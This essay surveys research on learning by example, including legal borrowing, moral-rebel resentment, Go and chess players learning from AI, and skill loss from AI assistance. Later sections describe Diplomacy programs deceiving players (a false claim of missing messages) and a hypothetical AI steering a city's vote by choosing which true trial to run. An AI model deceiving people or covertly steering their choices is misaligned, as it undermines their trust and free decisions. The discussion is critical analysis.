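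Japan is the model of a receptive country. It began reorganising its courts in the 1870s and brought in Western law piece by piece. Early drafts of its civil code followed French law, but the final version drew mainly on German law and left room for local custom. Colombia, by contrast, copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its drafters dropped a rule that new corporations needed state approval, apparently without considering the consequences. Colombia adopted the rule from Chile at the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed it.

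Berkowitz and colleagues then measured how well each country's legal institutions worked between 1980 and 1995, using an index that combined ratings of courts, corruption, the rule of law and the security of contracts and property. Unreceptive countries scored 3.0 points (0.7 of a standard deviation) lower than others with the same type of law and the same status in the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. French-style law was associated with a score 2.1 points lower. Receptive countries did about as well as the countries where the laws originated, so borrowing laws carefully seems to have worked as well as inventing them.

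The study also estimates what poor copying costs. Each point on the index goes with a rise of 0.329 in the natural logarithm of income per person, so the shortfall for an unreceptive country is:

0.329 × 3.017 ≈ 0.99

Lowering the logarithm of income by 0.99 divides income by about 2.7. By this estimate, careful borrowing would have raised Colombia's 1994 income per person from $1,400 to about $3,785.

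That seems too much to blame on how a country copied its laws a century earlier. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21. The analysis therefore depends heavily on the seven countries that break this pattern to separate the effect of poor copying from everything else that goes with OECD membership. Many unreceptive countries also got their laws from colonial rulers who harmed them in other ways, while Australia and Canada count as receptive because British settlers brought their own law with them. The result held when Berkowitz and colleagues reclassified several doubtful countries and used a second set of ratings from 1997–98. It is reasonable to conclude that careless or imposed borrowing is associated with weak courts, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

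### Resenting whoever does right

An example can also fail because people dislike whoever sets it. In an experiment in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008), participants read about a burglary and looked at a line-up in which the obvious culprit was the only Black suspect. They then evaluated someone who had supposedly done the same task before them, and who had either accused the Black suspect or refused to choose and called the task offensive. Participants who had not had to choose a suspect themselves preferred the person who refused. Those who had already accused the Black suspect disliked that person. They also expected the person to dislike them, which partly explained their hostility, and they were less hostile if they had first had a chance to affirm their own worth.

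In an earlier paper, Monin (2007) suggests why the two groups reacted so differently. People who compare themselves with someone who behaves well may be learning what is right, as they do when they compare opinions, or measuring their own strength of will, as they do when they compare abilities. Hearing that a friend spends her evenings at a soup kitchen can prompt either kind of comparison. The people who had not yet chosen a suspect could simply agree with the refuser, but those who had accused someone could agree only by admitting that they had done wrong.

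In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) looked for the same reaction to a real group. They asked 47 meat-eating students for three words they associated with vegetarians. The most common was "healthy", but 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated vegetarians as 0.3 points more moral than other people, but guessed that vegetarians would put the gap at 2.9 points. The larger the gap they expected vegetarians to see, the more negative their words tended to be. Minson and Monin did not ask vegetarians for their views, so the students may have resented a judgment that vegetarians don't make.

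A second experiment, with 255 students, varied the order of the questions. Half of the students thought about how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians, and the other half rated vegetarians first. Those who first thought about being judged rated vegetarians 0.17 points lower on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically significant difference.

But they did not become keener on meat. At the end, they defended eating it slightly less strongly than the other group, though the raw difference could be chance. Minson and Monin suggest that the other students defended meat because they had just felt judged and had no chance to respond by criticising vegetarians. Either way, the experiment does not show a backlash in the strict sense, because people can resent someone without becoming less willing to follow them. A city whose drivers complain that a neighbouring city is smug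 may be closer to lowering its speed limits than one whose drivers never mention the neighbour.

Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) point to workplace research in which people who objected on principle reminded colleagues of shared values and won their approval rather than hostility. Their own experiments suggest that people react better to an objector who has legitimate authority, because they expect someone in charge to speak up. An AI that declined to help with a biased hiring decision might be received worse than a manager who did the same, because few people think it is an AI's place to object.

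### Did imitating the West turn Eastern Europe against it?

Krastev and Holmes apply a similar idea to whole countries in *Explaining Eastern Europe*. They argue that after the Berlin Wall fell, Europe's division between communists and democrats gave way to one between imitators and the imitated. The East had chosen to imitate the West, but the relationship became a "moral hierarchy" in which the West looked down on its imitators. On this account, Eastern Europeans eventually rebelled against the humiliation of treating a foreign culture as superior to their own. *Explaining Eastern Europe* also attributes the backlash to a largely unspoken fear of national decline, in a region with ageing populations and low birth rates.

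Krastev makes a strong version of the claim in the National Endowment for Democracy's *The Big Question*, tracing the region's illiberal turn "neither to ideology nor to economics, but to imitation". A *Guardian* article quoted in Kubik's *Against the Imitation Thesis* makes the weaker claim that no single factor explains the rise of illiberal governments, but that resentment of imitation played a "decisive role".

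Critics prefer domestic explanations for the backlash. Democracy Digest's *Why the West is losing the fight for democracy* reports that Gabriel Schoenfeld of the Niskanen Center asks whether the cause was imitation or the damage that decades of communist rule had done to economic and political life. The American Interest's *Look Forward Not Back* (2019) notes that cronyism and mafia regimes replaced central planning in many places. People there could have turned against their rulers because they never got the system they were supposed to be imitating.

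It is hard to accept that resentment of imitation alone caused the backlash. Every country that joined the EU had to adopt the same body of law, but the government undermined the courts in Hungary and not in Estonia or the Czech Republic. If imitation bred resentment everywhere, something else must explain the difference. Economic hardship alone doesn't explain it either. Poland's economy kept growing through the financial crisis, yet the country elected a government hostile to its courts in 2015, while Latvia's democracy survived a fall in output of about 14% in 2009. Electoral rules mattered a great deal in Hungary, where about 53% of the vote in 2010 gave Viktor Orbán's party two-thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' support.

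Public opinion also fits the theory poorly. In 2019 the Pew Research Center found that large majorities of Poles and Hungarians still viewed the EU favourably. They may have liked its money and open borders more than its lectures, but they were not openly rejecting it as a model.

Krastev himself mentions another possible explanation in IPS Journal's *Democratic capitalism became synonymous with modernity*, which is that the backlash came when the liberal model was in crisis in the West itself. Eastern Europeans who watched banks fail in New York and London after 2008 had good reason to think less of the system they had copied, so they may have been reacting to its results rather than out of wounded pride.

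Resentment of imitation probably helped politicians like Orbán, who could use it to present attacks on judges as national self-respect. But EU membership depended on passing inspections, so these countries were not simply free to copy what they admired. Their experience is a better warning about supervised imitation than about example. Hondurans similarly objected to a zone they could not easily close.

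### Shaming and example

Governments sometimes go further and publicly condemn one another, but this often fails. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), the political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that the effect depends heavily on who is criticising. A leader who defies a rival's criticism can look like the nation's defender and may become more popular at home. Criticism from a friendly government is harder to dismiss, but friends have more to lose by offering it. Terman and Erik Voeten found this pattern in a United Nations process in which governments review one another's human rights records. Governments criticised their partners less harshly, yet they were more likely to accept a partner's recommendations.

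Shaming means naming a wrongdoer, demanding a change and threatening their reputation if they don't change. It is therefore a mild threat, whereas setting an example involves no demand. But people can still feel shamed by an example, as did the students who thought vegetarians were judging them. Terman's work suggests that this is more likely when the example comes from a rival. A Chinese official might see an American AI's well-run hospital as an accusation, but copy the same hospital without embarrassment if it were in Singapore.

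### When the example seems out of reach

Admiration can also discourage people. In *Superstars and Me*, Lockwood and Kunda (1997) had accounting students read about an outstanding final-year student in their field. First-year students, who still had time to achieve something similar, then rated themselves more highly than first-years who hadn't read about the student. Reading about the student did not raise final-year students' self-ratings. In another experiment, an outstanding student inspired students who thought intelligence could improve with effort, but not those who thought it was fixed.

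Professional golf is weak evidence that superior actors make others give up. In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), the economist Jennifer Brown found that players did worse in tournaments that Tiger Woods entered at the height of his career, by about 0.2 strokes in the first round and 0.8 strokes over the tournament. She argued that a golfer with little chance of first prize has less reason to try hard. Even if that is right, the effect is small in a contest where players take around 280 strokes, and it comes from competing with a superstar rather than learning from one. Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman later reanalysed the data and found that the effect did not hold up under other reasonable statistical methods.

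Mathematicians now have more reason than golfers to feel outclassed. In September 2026, a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). They objected to companies treating unsolved problems as mere benchmarks.

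Younger mathematicians have more to lose. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, collected answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Asked whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months, 69.9% said less likely. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives more figures from the survey's charts:

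| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research, as a result of AI | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a permanent-track job, as a result of AI | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The survey records what people expect and how they feel, but it cannot isolate the effect of watching AI succeed. Nobody has yet counted how many respondents leave. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn against treating it as rigorous data. It spread through colleagues, email lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further AI solutions, so feelings may have changed since.

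The question behind the 69.9% figure did not mention AI either, and other things can change young scientists' plans just as sharply. *Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists shortly after the American government began major changes to research funding in early 2025. The share who thought they would probably stay in academia was 22 percentage points lower than the share who recalled thinking so six months earlier. Some of the mathematicians may have been worried about funding too.

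Their written comments suggest that discouragement and competition both play a part. One respondent found it hard to do research when "none of the individual work will matter much in the future". Another compared the $2,000 it might cost to give a professor access to AI with $40,000 a year for a postdoc, and did not trust universities to choose well. The first respondent is discouraged, but the second may be predicting the job market correctly. Someone who leaves for that reason has not misunderstood AI's example, and encouragement will not bring them back.

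*青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report by DeepTech on an MIT mathematics department survey, says that more than half of the respondents would not want a career in which their main creative task was explaining what AI proves. This role is often offered to mathematicians as a consolation, but some respondents doubted that anyone would fund so many people to do it, or that AI would leave even this work to them for long.

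How people learned of the AI's success also mattered. One research group had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI. A visiting student heard about it and later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. The respondent who described this was not surprised that AI could solve the problem, but found it "unnerving" that the visitor had not warned them. An AI teaching by example could show the same ability on a problem nobody in the group had spent months on, or wait until somebody asked.

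### Making a good example easier to follow

Several studies suggest that people respond better to someone they could plausibly become. Hyemin Han and colleagues (2017) found that university students who read about attainable good deeds went on to do more voluntary service than those who read about extraordinary ones or read stories with no moral theme. In middle-school classes, stories about other pupils worked better than stories about great historical figures, though this comparison was between whole classes, which may have differed in other ways. A more capable actor cannot make itself ordinary, but it can let people it has helped set the example. A town council that rebuilt its junctions after an AI advised it, like the average farmers who taught their neighbours in Malawi, might be a better example than the AI itself.

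The line-up experiment suggests that timing can prevent some resentment, because the people who admired the refuser had not yet committed themselves to anything. If an AI shows a better way to run a new kind of clinic before doctors have spent years defending a worse one, fewer people have a reason to feel accused. With older practices, it might do better to present the change as a practical improvement and acknowledge what staff already do well, since people who felt secure about their own worth were less hostile.

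Visible sacrifice helps persuade people that an example is sincere. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied a campaign for home solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteer organisers who had installed panels through the campaign recruited 62.8% more residents than those who had not. The organisers weren't randomly assigned to install panels, so those who did may also have been keener or more persuasive. But follow-up experiments supported the explanation that people took the purchase as a sign that the organiser really believed in the panels.

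An AI has no roof on which to install solar panels, but its developer can make sacrifices that people can see. A company whose AI advises hospitals to publish their mistakes could publish its own, including those that lost it customers. This can conflict with the advice to avoid implied judgment, because a good deed that requires sacrifice may make others feel guiltier. Solar panels probably avoid this problem because they save money, so neighbours can install them without first admitting a fault.

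People also need to be free to change what they copy. Berkowitz and colleagues cautiously recommend that countries borrow law from places with a similar legal heritage, or first invest enough in information and training to make an informed choice. For complicated public services, Pritchett and colleagues think that much of the solution has to be worked out again each time. This slows copying and risks losing something important. For example, a town that adapts a junction to save money may leave out the raised island that protects pedestrians. The demonstrator can reduce this risk by explaining which parts matter and why. It can also encourage the town to count injuries before and after the work, which would reveal the missing island and any junctions that exist only on signs.

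## What have people learned from watching AI systems?

Players of chess and the board game Go have spent years studying programs far stronger than themselves. The effects are easier to study in games because players record every move and the result shows who won. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game broke a rule that Go players learn as children, and some people thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake. Lee said AlphaGo made him realise "I must study Go more". He retired in 2019, saying that even the best player could not defeat AI. Some of the mathematicians surveyed in 2026 felt similarly discouraged, but many other Go players kept studying.

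### Go players after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested whether those players improved. They took 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to judge each one. KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The quality of the player's decision, in percentage points, is:

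quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

For example, if KataGo's move gives the player a 52% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 49%, the decision scores 97. The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records. A game counted as more novel if that move came earlier.

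The quality of human Go play hardly changed from 1950 to 2016. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier, and they did so with much better moves. The first move outside a known sequence had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves on average, but afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse.

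Players learned more than a list of the programs' moves. The human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, improved too. So did replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. Moves 21 to 50 also got better, although 99% of games had reached a sequence new to the records by move 21. Players may still have memorised general ideas, such as invading a corner early, without fully understanding why they work.

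An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), suggests that professional Go players learned very little from watching AlphaGo win. It covers 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. For 19 months after Lee's defeat, players could study AlphaGo's games but could not look up why it had chosen a move, and their play barely improved. Leela Zero, a free program, came out in October 2017, soon followed by tools that show the chance of winning after any move and how the AI would continue. Play then improved clearly, mostly in the first 50 moves. Professionals who could not use the programs because they were doing military service did not improve, which makes other explanations less likely.

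The researchers conclude that players needed to see the AI's reasoning. But the tools did not explain moves in words, and they also gave players far more positions to study than AlphaGo's published games had. Perhaps their main advantage was that players could test moves. A brilliant move may be good only for a program that can follow it up perfectly, much as planting in pits may help only a farmer who weeds at the right time. With Leela Zero, a player could try a weaker follow-up and see how much worse it was.

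People can also understand an AI's method and still decide not to copy all of it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour. One comes from Markus Zijlstra, an expert at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and war in Europe. Zijlstra adopted some habits of the program Diplodocus, such as giving up home territory to hold places that are easier to defend. But he would not copy its opening for Germany, which relies on France not attacking. He thought the opening would probably improve his average result, but he hated the idea of throwing away games he would otherwise have done well in. His choice may be reasonable, since a program trained to maximise its average score may accept more risk than a person wants to.

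### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new ideas directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for simple patterns in these numbers that were stronger in the plans AlphaZero chose than in those it rejected. They kept only patterns that carried information missing from human games and that another AI program could learn to use. They then made puzzles from positions where a pattern was especially strong. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop just to get Black to chase it away with a pawn. Moving the pawn weakens Black's defences enough to make a queen sacrifice worthwhile a few moves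 later.

Four grandmasters, all among the world's best players, first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same positions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The numbers of correct answers below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's analysis | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
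| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, raising their combined score from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But two of them got only one and two more puzzles right, which could easily be luck. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group tried both sets without seeing AlphaZero's analysis. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. One did worse on an idea that involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back a lost pawn, and rejected the right move in a later puzzle after finding it in an earlier one.

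The method may be more useful than these scores. An AI with thousands of discoveries could test which ones a weaker AI can learn, then show people those first. But Schut and colleagues warn that what is easy to teach an AI may not be easy to teach a person.

### A strategy that outlived the machines

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,155 people and a proper comparison group. Players made ten moves through a network of 12 places, and each move won or lost points. They could see only the moves available from where they stood. A player who avoided losses could win 200 points ten times, for a total of 2,000. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points, which led to a part of the network where every move could win 400:

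7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

Most people never looked there. They took three losses in 260 practice attempts, while choosing moves at random would have produced 736 such attempts. First-generation players, who had six practice networks, became even more reluctant to take losses as they went on.

The researchers divided the players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In 15 of these populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. The machines had learned the best strategy in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

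Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched a replay of the chosen player's moves, repeated them, then tried the same network on their own and got feedback. After doing this four times, they played four new networks, and the next generation could learn from their moves on these.

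In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that started with machines, people learned the strategy, and in nine of them people were still using it in the last generation, four generations after the machines had gone. In the first generation after the machines, 90% of players chose to learn from a machine. By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations was linked to a machine through a chain of teachers.

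Many of them also understood the strategy they copied. After watching others, about 40% of players in the mixed populations described deliberately taking losses, compared with 2% in the all-human ones. But their advantage over players in the all-human populations shrank from about 405 points per network in the first generation after the machines to 229 in the last. Six populations lost the strategy entirely. With only eight players in each generation, a strategy can die out if the few who know it play badly or if nobody chooses to learn from them.

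### When an AI's discovery spreads

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that machines can change how people solve problems only if people would rarely find a machine's strategy themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. They used a computer simulation to test what happens when one of these conditions is missing.

In the simulation, each human player makes ten attempts to find the best strategy, each with a 1% chance of being in the right direction. If one in 1,000 attempts in the right direction succeeds, one person has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the strategy, and 20 generations of 20 people together have about a 4% chance. At the same success rate, a machine that makes 100,000 attempts, half of them in the right direction, is almost certain to find it.

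The machines add little if the strategy is easy to find, because people discover it without them. If the strategy is hard to pass on, it doesn't spread, or it fades within a few generations. It also fails to spread if scores depend heavily on luck or people pay little attention to them, because learners then choose the wrong teachers. In the experiment, the scores were clear and 87% of players chose the best teacher available. Governments comparing hospitals seldom have such a simple measure.

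The researchers also had trouble designing a task that met all three conditions. In some early trials people found the answer by themselves, and in others the solution was too long and exact for them to learn. The experiment therefore shows that people can preserve an AI's discovery without the AI, but it doesn't show that this would happen often.

Their example of a discovery people have not learned from is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists can use its predictions, but these have not given them new intuitions of the kind Go players got from AlphaGo. Anyone can remember a rule such as "take three losses first" and apply it to a new network, but a biologist who had studied a thousand of AlphaFold's predictions would probably still need the program for the next protein. Like the AI that a farmer hires to grow maize, AlphaFold can be very useful without making anyone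 better at what it does.

### Watching, being taught and delegating

Go professionals have a strong reason to learn from AI because they aren't allowed to use it during matches. Most people at work or school can keep asking an AI for answers, and several recent studies suggest that people who do this learn less.

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, people practised fractions with or without an AI that gave answers on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had practised with the AI solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the others. The gap was larger in an experiment on reading comprehension, at 76% against 89%. It was largest in the first experiment, also on fractions, but there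 weak students were less likely to be screened out of the AI group, because they could pass by copying the AI's answers.

In the second experiment, the damage was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers:

| How people practised | Number of people | Problems solved without AI | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked the AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
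| Had the AI but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start, although all the groups scored about the same on a short test beforehand. The final test came right after about 15 minutes of practice, so Liu and colleagues cannot say whether the harm lasts or grows with daily use.

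Longer studies have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than a comparison group during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better during practice and showed no clear harm in the exam. In another trial, access to an AI assistant raised people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access.

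Two newer studies of games and puzzles had similar results. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had an AI assistant for the board games Connect Four and Othello. The assistant always knew the best next move, so the quality of its advice varied little. People who explained their own thinking to it tended to play better afterwards without help, and those who asked it for the solution tended to play worse. Both correlations were modest (0.36 and −0.22). *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people asked for help with logic puzzles more often when they had to give up less to get it. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and people who put in more effort themselves improved more.

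How much people learn seems to depend on how much of the thinking they do themselves. The players in the network experiment watched a solution, copied it, and then had to try on their own. Go players with Leela Zero could test their own ideas. Someone who gets the answer to a fractions problem has not seen how to solve the next one, and has missed a chance to practise. But Fan points out that no experiment has randomly assigned how much of the thinking people do, only the kind of help they get, so this explanation remains unproven.

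An AI could teach by example by showing people how it solved one problem and leaving them to try the next. That would annoy people who only want the answer, often with good reason. A nurse converting a dose in an emergency should get the number at once and can practise later.

### Does good conduct spread in the same way?

People in the network experiment copied the machines because they could see that doing so would earn them more points. Being honest or generous often leaves a person worse off, at least in the short run, so others have less reason to copy them.

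In their 2021 review *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan concluded that an AI acting as a role model or adviser might not yet corrupt people more than another person would. They worried more about AI that acts as a partner or carries out tasks for people, because it lets people profit from wrongdoing while feeling good about themselves. An experiment that Köbis and colleagues published in 2025 supports this worry. When people reported die rolls themselves and higher numbers earned them more money, about 95% were honest. When they could hand the reporting to a machine and give it only a general goal, such as making more profit, fewer than one in five were honest.

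Experiments in which people watch a machine behave well are rarer. In one, by Jochen Peter and colleagues (2021), 61 children aged 8 to 10 took turns with a robot in a game and could give away stickers they had won. Children who saw the robot give away many stickers gave away more than children who saw it give away few. It is unclear whether adults would respond the same way. The public goods experiment with a player labelled as an AI can't be used to answer this, because people could not see what that player gave.

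Research on advice suggests that it may be easier for an AI to make people worse than better. Margarita Leib and colleagues (2024) gave people advice before they reported die rolls for money. Advice that encouraged lying made them less honest, but advice that encouraged honesty had no clear effect, perhaps because the dishonest advice also told people how to earn more. The results did not depend on whether a person or an AI had written the advice, or on whether people knew which.

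*How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from a simulation. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play seven members of a tribe short of food, along with a respected elder who always cooperated. Over 30 simulated days, robbery and overuse of the tribe's resources fell by about 65%. But the researchers had set up the followers to look to the elder as an example, and they ran the simulation only three times. GPT-4o was also trained on many stories in which villagers follow a wise elder, so it may have been reproducing a familiar plot.

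People who learn from an AI because it wins may also pick up its bad conduct. In one game of Diplomacy, Diplodocus won Zijlstra's trust with a series of friendly moves, then attacked as soon as he left himself exposed. Cicero, a related program that negotiates in ordinary language, stopped replying to allies when an honest answer would have hurt its position. It often told them later that it had not seen their message in time, and many forgave it. Both tactics worked, so a player who chose whom to copy by score alone, as most people did in the network experiment, would have good reason to learn them.

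## Would an AI's example stay free of control, and what could it not fix?

Diplodocus and Cicero won partly by deceiving people. A much more capable AI might not need to deceive anyone. If it could predict how people would react to everything it might show them, it could bring about a particular result by choosing which true thing to show.

### Five honest pilots

Suppose an AI advises a congested city that can afford one trial. The AI could test a charge for driving into the centre, free buses, rebuilt junctions, cycle lanes or a ban on cars near schools. Each would do some good, and the AI would report the results truthfully. It knows from polls and earlier votes that voters would keep the charge, the buses or the junctions after seeing them work, but would reject the cycle lanes and the ban.

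The AI can therefore give the city any of those three policies, or prevent any change by testing a policy that voters will reject. Whichever it picks, the vote is free and nobody has lied. If an official had chosen the trial at random, voters could have seen the same results and voted the same way, but nobody would have chosen the outcome for them.

The AI has not threatened or forced anyone, and the city could still try the other four policies later, so this isn't control. But it is manipulation if voters assume the AI tested free buses because they were the best of the five policies, when it did so because it wanted the city to have them. Their beliefs about the buses are true, but the AI has misled them about the alternatives. If only the AI can run such trials, this also comes close to control, because voters can't realistically choose a policy that nobody will ever test.

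Today's AI models become little more persuasive when they know whom they are addressing. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. In experiments with 76,977 British adults, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tailoring added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. But the AI in the city only needs to know how the majority would vote on five policies, not which words would persuade each voter, and a good polling company could already tell it much of that.

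### Whether prediction leaves people any choice

The online discussion *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* opens with the most general form of this worry. If an AI understood people better than they understood themselves, it could arrange for them to choose whatever it liked. Human control would then be an illusion, even if the AI meant well.

One participant replied that this depends on how many things the AI has preferences about. If it had a preference about everything, even a very slight one for someone to sip their water at 10:04:22 rather than three seconds later, it would arrange the person's whole life, including the sip. But its designers could give it "slack", meaning it has no preference among many of the things people might choose. It could still predict those choices, but would have no reason to influence them.

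Another participant imagined an AI that could manipulate people but has no wish to. The person who started the discussion doubted that this means much if the AI could get people to ask for anything without coercing them. The doubt is reasonable in the case of the five pilots, because even an AI with no wish to steer the city has to test something, and it knows what will follow. It could, however, let the council choose the trial, draw lots, or run all five on a smaller scale. Slack is therefore more useful when a procedure takes the choice away from the AI.

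Slack also needs limits, since an AI that didn't care whether pedestrians died at a junction would be a bad adviser. A sensibly designed AI might care about preventing serious harm and giving people accurate information, and be indifferent among the remaining options. One participant would let a well-designed AI make the big decisions, because flawed officials make them now and ordinary people have little say either way. But voters can remove officials and may have no way to remove the AI.

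### Five conditions for an acceptable example

The cases so far suggest five conditions that an AI's example should meet:

- Open purpose: the AI says what it hopes others will copy and why it chose to show them this.
- Failures as well as successes: it publishes the bad results along with the good ones.
- Real alternatives: people can see or try something the AI did not pick, with help from someone else if they need it.
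- Ability to decline: those who ignore the example keep everything they had before.
- Reversibility: those who copy it can change their minds at a price they can afford.

The single trial of free buses fails the first condition if the AI hides its reasons, and it fails the third if nobody else can run trials. Other cases fail for different reasons. The Chinese state videos left out failures, countries that ignore a neighbour's tax cut can lose investment, and Honduras could not close Próspera cheaply.

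A good test of open purpose is whether the example would still work if the AI explained its choice. Kant proposed a similar test in *Perpetual Peace*, where he called a policy towards others unjust if it could succeed only in secret. If the AI announced that it had tested buses because it wanted them and knew voters would agree, some voters would ask to see the other four trials.

No AI could meet all five conditions perfectly. Running all five trials gives voters real alternatives, but each trial gets only a fifth of the money, which makes it harder to tell a good policy from a lucky one. A vaccination can't be reversed, but that is hardly a reason to refuse it when the evidence is strong. A choice that is reversible at first can also become harder to reverse. A hospital that lets an AI make its diagnoses could go back to relying on its doctors in the first year, but perhaps not in the tenth,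 when they are out of practice. The conditions matter most where the AI might be wrong and many people would copy the same mistake.

### One model's habits

One AI model may talk to hundreds of millions of people, while a council that sets an example reaches a few neighbouring towns. The model's habits can then spread even if nobody intends them to.

The clearest evidence comes from word choice. ChatGPT's early versions used "delve" far more often than people did. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024, since extended to 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for such words in 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation. To estimate how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words that had followed the same trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release,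 "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

In an experiment with 496 people, an AI partner in a picture-guessing game said "mug" to some players and "cup" to others, and did the same with other pairs of words. After a three-minute break, players described new pictures aloud without the AI. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the AI's vocabulary.

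Players had no reason to think that "mug" was the better word, so they were not learning from results. But people can resist once they notice. After journalists and social media users made "delve" famous as a sign of AI writing, speakers began to avoid it, and on business podcasts its use fell 30% below the estimate. Later versions of ChatGPT also used it less, which may explain part of the fall.

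It does little harm if people pick up the same words from an AI, but picking up the same ideas could do more. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked people to write metaphors and measured how much each one resembled the average of the others, on a scale where 1 means identical. When an AI suggested the ideas, similarity rose from 0.42 to 0.46 among native English speakers and from 0.40 to 0.45 among non-native speakers. When people thought of their own metaphors and the AI only helped explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI, although the explanations became more alike.

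Other studies also link AI to less variety. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined the available experiments and found that AI help reduced the variety of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, but this estimate is based on only six results from 1,017 participants. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI's ideas were less varied than people's in all five datasets it compared. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that AI made the writing simpler and more uniform but left the content much the same.

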